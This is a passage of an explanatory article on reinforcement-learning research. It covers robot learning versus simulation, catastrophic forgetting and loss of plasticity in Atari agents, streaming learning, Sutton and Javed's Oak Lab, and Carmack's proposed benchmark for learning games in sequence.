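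In the third experiment, agents learned Pong or Kangaroo for six hours, then switched to the other body and continued learning for another six. Their performance dropped at the switch and then improved, though six more hours of practice might have improved it anyway. The team made only two or three runs per game. The experiment shows that an agent can continue learning after a change of body, but it doesn't show how quickly or completely the agent recovers.

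### Would it be better to learn in simulation?

Javed and colleagues take these results as support for learning directly on each robot. The usual alternative is to train a policy in simulation, where practice is fast and nothing breaks, and then copy it to the robot. They argue that if two nearly identical robots differ enough to spoil a policy, a simulator could differ from the real robot even more. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 review, warns that a policy can also do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, although it finds recent progress in transferring policies to real robots very promising.

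Keen has not tested policies from simulation on its own robot, but other teams have tried training in simulation for similar machines. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built to play KLASK, a table game in which each player moves a magnet under the board to steer a striker and knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The team considered training on the hardware impractical because reinforcement learning needs so much experience. Their simulator ran 20 million steps in about 12 minutes. At 50 commands a second, the robot would need more than four days of play to complete as many.

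Their first policies failed immediately on the real robot because the simulated motors followed commands more exactly than the real ones did. The team then recorded the real motors for several minutes and trained a small neural network to predict their response from the last ten commands and speeds. With this network in the simulator, new policies worked on the robot without further training. They still played poorly, winning one game in ten against a recreational player. The striker often moved in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres, much like the Pong paddle on Keen's second robot.

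The closest comparison is *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, an undated project in which a Stretch 3, a general-purpose robot with an arm, plays Pong with an arcade stick. Its developer timed about 1,100 movements of the real stick, which averaged around 300 milliseconds, and modeled those measurements. The simulator then drew random delays from the model. The simulated stick also passed through its neutral position between directions, as a real one does.

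Training took about 3 million steps without delay, 50 million with a constant delay and 500 million with random delays. The constant-delay policies did badly on the real robot, but the policy trained with random delays won there, mostly by finding a spot where the paddle hardly had to move. In simulation, it won by about 14 points on average, compared with about 20 for a policy that faced no delay.

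At 30 steps a second, 500 million steps would take more than six months of real play, while Keen's agents had five and a half hours. Learning on the robot therefore required far less experience, at least in these two projects, but simulated experience is easy to generate, and the developer did get a working policy. The random delays also weaken the argument from Keen's second experiment. Keen's policies had used only one robot, so their training hadn't prepared them for another. A policy trained with many different delays may cope better with a new robot than one trained on the exact timing of a single machine.

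In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), including Javed and Modayil, tested both learning directly on the robot and training in simulation, using the same four-legged robot. Two different algorithms learned to walk on the robot in about an hour. Ten policies trained only in simulation also walked in the right direction without further learning, but the one that was fastest in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. Simulation also helped with direct learning, since the team tried 100 settings for one of the algorithms in the simulator before running it on the robot.

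Some roboticists expect simulation to replace reinforcement learning on physical robots. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicts that robots will be trained like language models, first on demonstrations at large scale and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. Keen's robot would make part of this prediction easy to test. The Devbox already runs the same emulator that researchers use for training, so a simulation would have to imitate only the camera, the joystick and the delays. Javed and colleagues propose training policies for hundreds of millions of simulated frames and then trying them on the physical system. Such a policy could also continue learning on the robot, as the agents in the third experiment did.

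## Can an agent learn a series of games without forgetting the earlier ones?

In Keen's robot experiments, each agent learned one game. Carmack wants an agent that can master a game, spend millions of steps on others, and quickly regain its old level when it returns to the first. People do this fairly well and keep much of a skill for years without practice. In his 2025 notes for Keen Technologies, Carmack writes that current agents play almost at random when they return to an old game. He calls this unacceptable, even though they relearn the game faster than they first learned it.

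### Why new games damage old skills

A single agent can learn many games if it practises them in parallel. Learning them one after another is much harder, because the agent's neural network uses the same weights for every game. Carmack says that every update to the weights changes the network's output for every possible picture, even if only slightly.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows the problem. Suppose it rates a position in Breakout as a + b and a position in Pong as a. After training on Breakout, a is 2 and b is 3, which gives the correct Breakout rating of 5. The agent then switches to Pong, where the correct rating is 0. Training lowers a to 0, which fixes the Pong rating but reduces the Breakout rating to 3. Nothing corrects this mistake, because the agent is no longer playing Breakout. If the agent had practised both games together, the Breakout examples would have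 raised b to 5, and both ratings would have been right.

Carmack points out that the side effects of learning other games become destructive after billions of steps, even if they are random. In a network with millions of weights, these effects might behave like random noise and mostly cancel out, but what remains typically grows with the square root of the number of steps. A million random changes typically move an action's value about a thousand times as far as one change does. Even a small shift can spoil the agent's play, because the best two actions often have nearly equal values.

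A replay buffer mixes earlier games into the training data, but only while it still contains samples from them. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four parking tasks in turn. One of them, SAC, learns from a replay buffer. It could still do the first task after moving to the second, but lost the skill as newer experience replaced the old samples.

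### Forgetting, loss of plasticity and negative transfer

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi et al., 2026) measured it on six Atari games, with sticky actions and no label to identify the current game. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the score of the paper's own agent after training on that game alone. One of the agents tested was DreamerV3, a well-known agent that learns a simulation of its environment and practises inside it. After training on all six games in sequence, DreamerV3 averaged −0.03 across them, no better than random play. With the order reversed, it averaged 0.01.

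Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it on Atari. Joseph Modayil, one of the researchers, later worked at Keen. The team had Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, cycle through five or ten games, with 20 million frames on each visit and no resets in between. Rainbow did relatively well on its first visit to a game. On later visits to most games it learned more slowly and usually finished with a worse policy, until it stopped improving at all.

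Forgetting alone can't explain Rainbow's low scores. The researchers compared Rainbow with a hypothetical agent that forgets everything at each switch and learns every game from scratch. That agent would reach the same score on every visit to a game, and Rainbow scored lower. Fewer and fewer units in Rainbow's network were active. An inactive unit outputs zero and passes no correction back to its incoming weights, so the weights changed less on each visit even though the errors remained large. The researchers got better results with a type of unit that has a second output, which is active whenever the first is not.

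Agents have less trouble when the tasks are similar. When Rainbow cycled through variants of Freeway, it recovered faster on each return and exceeded its earlier scores. Its scores still declined on variants of Breakout. The experiments took more than a month, so the team averaged only five runs and presented the results as showing that such failures can happen, not that they always do.

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) also found plasticity loss throughout a different family of algorithms whenever the task changed. Several published remedies failed, and some did worse than no remedy. "Regenerative" methods, which keep pulling the network back towards a fresh state, helped consistently. In a second experiment by Alyahya and colleagues, DreamerV3 trained on each of the six games in two separate periods of equal length. Its score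 at the end of the second period was typically only 73% of its score at the end of the first.

Carmack sees BBF's resets as a sign of a basic fault, and loss of plasticity helps explain why. Discarding learned weights greatly improves BBF's scores, so the old weights must have been hindering further learning. Resets also work poorly for an agent that must remember many games, because each reset erases old skills, which the agent can relearn only from the data still in its buffer.

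Negative transfer occurs when earlier games make a new one harder to learn. Researchers measure it by comparing an agent's progress on a game within a sequence to its progress when learning that game alone. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a positive value means faster learning than from scratch and a negative value means slower learning. Carmack's example is Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on many tasks in parallel and introduced in 2022. According to Keen Technologies' slides, learning a new game from scratch worked better than continuing from Gato's trained network.

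Carmack finds this especially disappointing because he thinks an agent that has spent weeks mastering dozens of games should be better at starting a new one. He complains that even the best agents still play "like an idiot" at first. OpenAI once ran a contest with Sonic games to encourage this kind of transfer, but he says the winners learned from scratch, since a million steps was enough to learn that way.

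The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Alyahya and colleagues' agent averaged 19% lower scores while learning games in sequence than while learning each one alone, or 9% lower with the order reversed. DreamerV3 averaged higher scores in sequence than alone with one order, and lower scores with the other. The results seem to depend heavily on which games come first.

### Why Carmack won't tell the agent which game it is playing

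Forgetting is easy to prevent if the agent is told which game it is playing, because the programmer can give each game its own weights and switch between them. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods that receive a task label and store what they learned for each task, which almost guarantees that they don't forget earlier tasks.

Carmack considers this cheating. He sees "no moral difference" between reaching a new level and switching to another game. A new level can bring new scenery, enemies and rules, yet the agent gets no label for it. The same objection applies to schedules timed to the game changes, such as adding random exploration or resetting the network at the start of each game.

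His rule stops the programmer from deciding in advance where one task ends and the next begins. It doesn't hide much information, because Pong and Ms. Pac-Man look nothing alike and a network can easily learn to tell them apart. An agent could still develop separate parts for separate games, but it would have to work out the divisions itself. This seems a fair requirement for a company that wants a general learner, though it excludes methods that would be useful for a robot with a fixed list of jobs.

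### Should an agent store its past?

Keen's researchers disagreed about how to prevent forgetting. Sutton and Modayil favoured streaming learning, in which the agent learns from each moment once and stores no raw experience. Carmack doubted that such an agent could learn diverse tasks over days of training. He agreed that the brain doesn't keep recordings of everything a person sees, but thought long-term memory of particular events was separate from the rule that picks actions.

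Carmack therefore considered the opposite approach, a replay buffer that keeps everything. An Atari frame has 160 by 210 pixels, and one byte can store each pixel's colour. At 15 frames a second, a day of play takes about 44 gigabytes uncompressed, so a terabyte holds 23 days. He is right that terabytes of storage aren't crazy, but the agent would still have to divide its training time among more and more games.

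Carmack also warns that an agent learning from old recordings can develop "a coherent fantasy untested by reality." Suppose the paddle in recordings of Breakout always moves left from a certain position, and the agent's network wrongly estimates that moving right is worth 9 points. A live agent would try moving right, miss the ball and lower the rating. An agent that only studies the recordings never tests that estimate. Its learning rule takes the highest available rating as the value of a position, so the mistaken 9 also raises the ratings of earlier positions.

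The results of Alyahya and colleagues suggest that this danger is manageable, at least with six games. Their agent is DreamerV3 with a different replay buffer. Half of the buffer holds the latest experience, and the other half holds a random sample of everything so far. Its capacity is 524,288 observations, the same as in the ordinary DreamerV3 they compared it with. After one pass through the games, the modified agent averaged 0.55 on the scale where 1 is the performance from training on one game alone. With the games in reverse order, it averaged 0.81. When each game was visited twice, the agent's performance dropped by an average of 0.08 between leaving a game and returning to it, compared with 1.12 for ordinary DreamerV3.

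This made the agent learn more slowly, because it spends part of every update on old games. The team also had to set the size of the rewards for each game in advance, using separate training runs. The settings ranged from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. The agent didn't receive a label during training, but the designers used knowledge of each game that Carmack's ideal agent wouldn't have. A fixed-size buffer also keeps less of each game as the number of games grows.

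Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, used stored experience differently. Their agent keeps old situations together with the ratings it gave them at the time, and adds a penalty to its training:

penalty = λ × average of (current rating − stored rating)²

The number λ sets how strongly the agent holds on to its old ratings. The stored ratings don't change while the agent plays something else, so they can't drift into the fantasy Carmack described, but any mistakes in them also remain. The agent refreshes the ratings when it returns to the task. This method beat standard remedies for forgetting in every environment the researchers tried. However, the tasks in each series were closely related, such as Flappy Bird with a slightly narrower gap between the pipes each time. The agent also needs a task label with each stored situation so that it refreshes the right ratings,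 and Carmack's rule forbids such labels.

### How far has streaming learning come?

Until recently, streaming learning seemed nearly unworkable with neural networks. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) reduced DQN's replay buffer to a single time step and tested it on 58 Atari games. The modified DQN stayed close to random play even when the researchers picked the best of 30 settings for each game.

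Their solution, Stream-X, combines several ways of keeping updates stable. It rescales the pictures, rewards and signals inside the network to a standard range, and starts with most connections at zero so that different inputs interfere less. It also limits how far an update can move each weight w:

v ← the larger of βv and |u|

w ← w + αu/v

Here u is the proposed change to the weight, and v tracks the largest recent change and fades at a rate set by β. The weight can move by at most the step size α in one update. A normal replay agent averages over many samples, which limits the influence of one surprising moment. The limit on each update gives Stream-X similar protection without averaging over samples.

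Stream-X often performed about as well as agents with replay buffers while using the same settings for every game. One version learned Pong on a microcontroller, a tiny computer with very little memory. Another learned to control a simulated four-legged robot and repeatedly recovered when the floor's friction changed, doing better than two standard algorithms.

These results counter the old objection that streaming learning doesn't work with neural networks, but they don't test Carmack's question of whether a streaming agent could remember Breakout after days of Pong and Qbert. The main Atari experiments used the older allowance of 200 million frames per game and trained a new agent for each game. The experiment with the changing floor is closer to his problem, but the robot had the same task throughout.

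Streaming agents also still need a lot of experience. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) call them "notoriously sample-inefficient" in *Squeezing More from the Stream*. Their agent improved on earlier streaming agents by predicting its own future internal representations, as BBF does. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) lists four-legged walking and handling objects among the robotics tasks that are still difficult to learn from scratch by streaming.

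### Oak Lab and continual backpropagation

On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed announced that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. Constantin reports that Sutton praised Carmack and Keen and described the new company as "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas rather than more tweaks. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that he also wrote that Oak Lab shares Keen's belief in reinforcement learning and run-time experience. On its website, Oak Lab promises algorithms that learn without storing or replaying data. That matches Sutton's side of the earlier argument, but neither he nor Javed gave it as a reason for leaving in the statements that Constantin and Nichols quote.

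Sutton and Javed base their plans on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent. On this view, an agent can never learn everything in advance and has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. His proposed cure has two parts.

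For the first part, every weight gets its own step size, which the agent learns from experience:

change in weight i = αᵢ × proposed change

Most weights would have a tiny step size αᵢ and hardly change when the agent meets something new. In the toy example, giving the weight a a small step size, and a weight that only Pong uses a larger one, would let the agent learn Pong without getting worse at Breakout. The agent would have to discover which weights to protect, and keep protecting them during long periods when it isn't playing the old game and gets no evidence that they matter.

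The second part is continual backpropagation, a change to the standard method of training neural networks. Backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight accordingly. Training normally begins with random weights, which give the network a wide variety of units. Sutton argues that training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines whether they become useful. DesPardes' *This AI Learns Continuously From New Experiences* describes the study behind the method, in which Dohare and colleagues selectively reset units in a network, leaving most of it unchanged, and tested this on a long series of image-recognition tasks.

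This method resembles BBF's resets on a much smaller scale, and it addresses the inactive units that Abbas and colleagues found in Rainbow. The success of regenerative methods in Juliani and Ash's experiments also makes it plausible. But all of this evidence is about loss of plasticity, and a network can remain excellent at learning new things and still forget old ones. The method could even make forgetting worse, because a unit that matters only for Breakout may look useless while the agent plays Pong.

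Sutton's claim of a cure for forgetting therefore depends mostly on the learned step sizes, and on the two parts working well together. He said Oak Lab hopes to achieve that combination in the next couple of years. Javed added that an existing language model couldn't switch to these algorithms and would have to train from scratch, learning how to learn along with everything else.

### The benchmark Carmack proposed

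Carmack's proposal for measuring progress has an agent play a set of games in a fixed cycle and counts only its scores in the last cycle. The slides from Keen Technologies suggest eight games, three cycles and 400,000 frames per visit, all with question marks. The total is

8 games × 3 cycles × 400,000 frames = 9.6 million frames

or about 44 hours at 60 frames a second. That is slightly less than the 10.4 million frames needed to run Atari 100k once on all 26 games. The agent would have the full set of eighteen actions, with sticky actions on and perhaps added latency. There would be no separate test phase, so its clumsy moments would count.

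If the program switches games in the middle of play, the agent may treat the interruption as a death and, as Carmack puts it, "hallucinate a reason" for it. The program should therefore send a separate signal for an interruption, or wait until the current game is over before switching.

The score to beat would be BBF's when it learns each game from scratch. An agent that forgets loses points at the beginning of its last visit, and one that has lost plasticity fails to improve during the visit. An agent that forgets everything but relearns as fast as BBF would only tie, so to win, an agent has to benefit from its earlier visits. Unlike the final score, the learning curves from all three cycles would show which failure caused a poor result. Negative transfer, for instance, would already appear in the first cycle as slower learning on the later games.

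Carmack doesn't explain how his proposed benchmark would combine scores from different games, and a plain sum would mostly reflect the games that give out the most points. The benchmark is also too short to settle the argument about replay. Only 13 hours pass between visits to the same game, and an agent could store every picture it had seen, since the pictures from all 2.4 million decisions would take up about 80 gigabytes.

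Agents that update as often as BBF could lose plasticity within three cycles, even though their visits to each game are much shorter than the 20 million frames Rainbow had. At full strength, BBF makes 800,000 updates in 400,000 frames. Rainbow would make 1.25 million updates in 20 million frames at the usual rate of one every four decisions.

Keen doesn't appear to have published this benchmark or any results on learning games in sequence. Other researchers have run similar tests. *CORA* (2021), a set of benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning, drew on earlier work with sequences of Atari games. The comparison below of the two closest experiments with Carmack's proposal counts four frames per decision.

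| | Games | Visits to each game | Decisions per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmack's proposal | 8 | 3 | 100,000 |
| Abbas and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 5 million |
| Alyahya and colleagues | 6 | 2 | about 740,000 |

Both experiments added randomness to the games, and neither reset the agent between games. Alyahya and colleagues come closest to Carmack's conditions, but their agent made over seven times as many decisions per visit, and they didn't compare it with BBF. Two visits also give little basis for judging whether an agent can keep learning this way. Poole and colleagues point out that many studies of forgetting stop after two cycles or never repeat the tasks, although an agent's ability to learn can keep declining on later visits.
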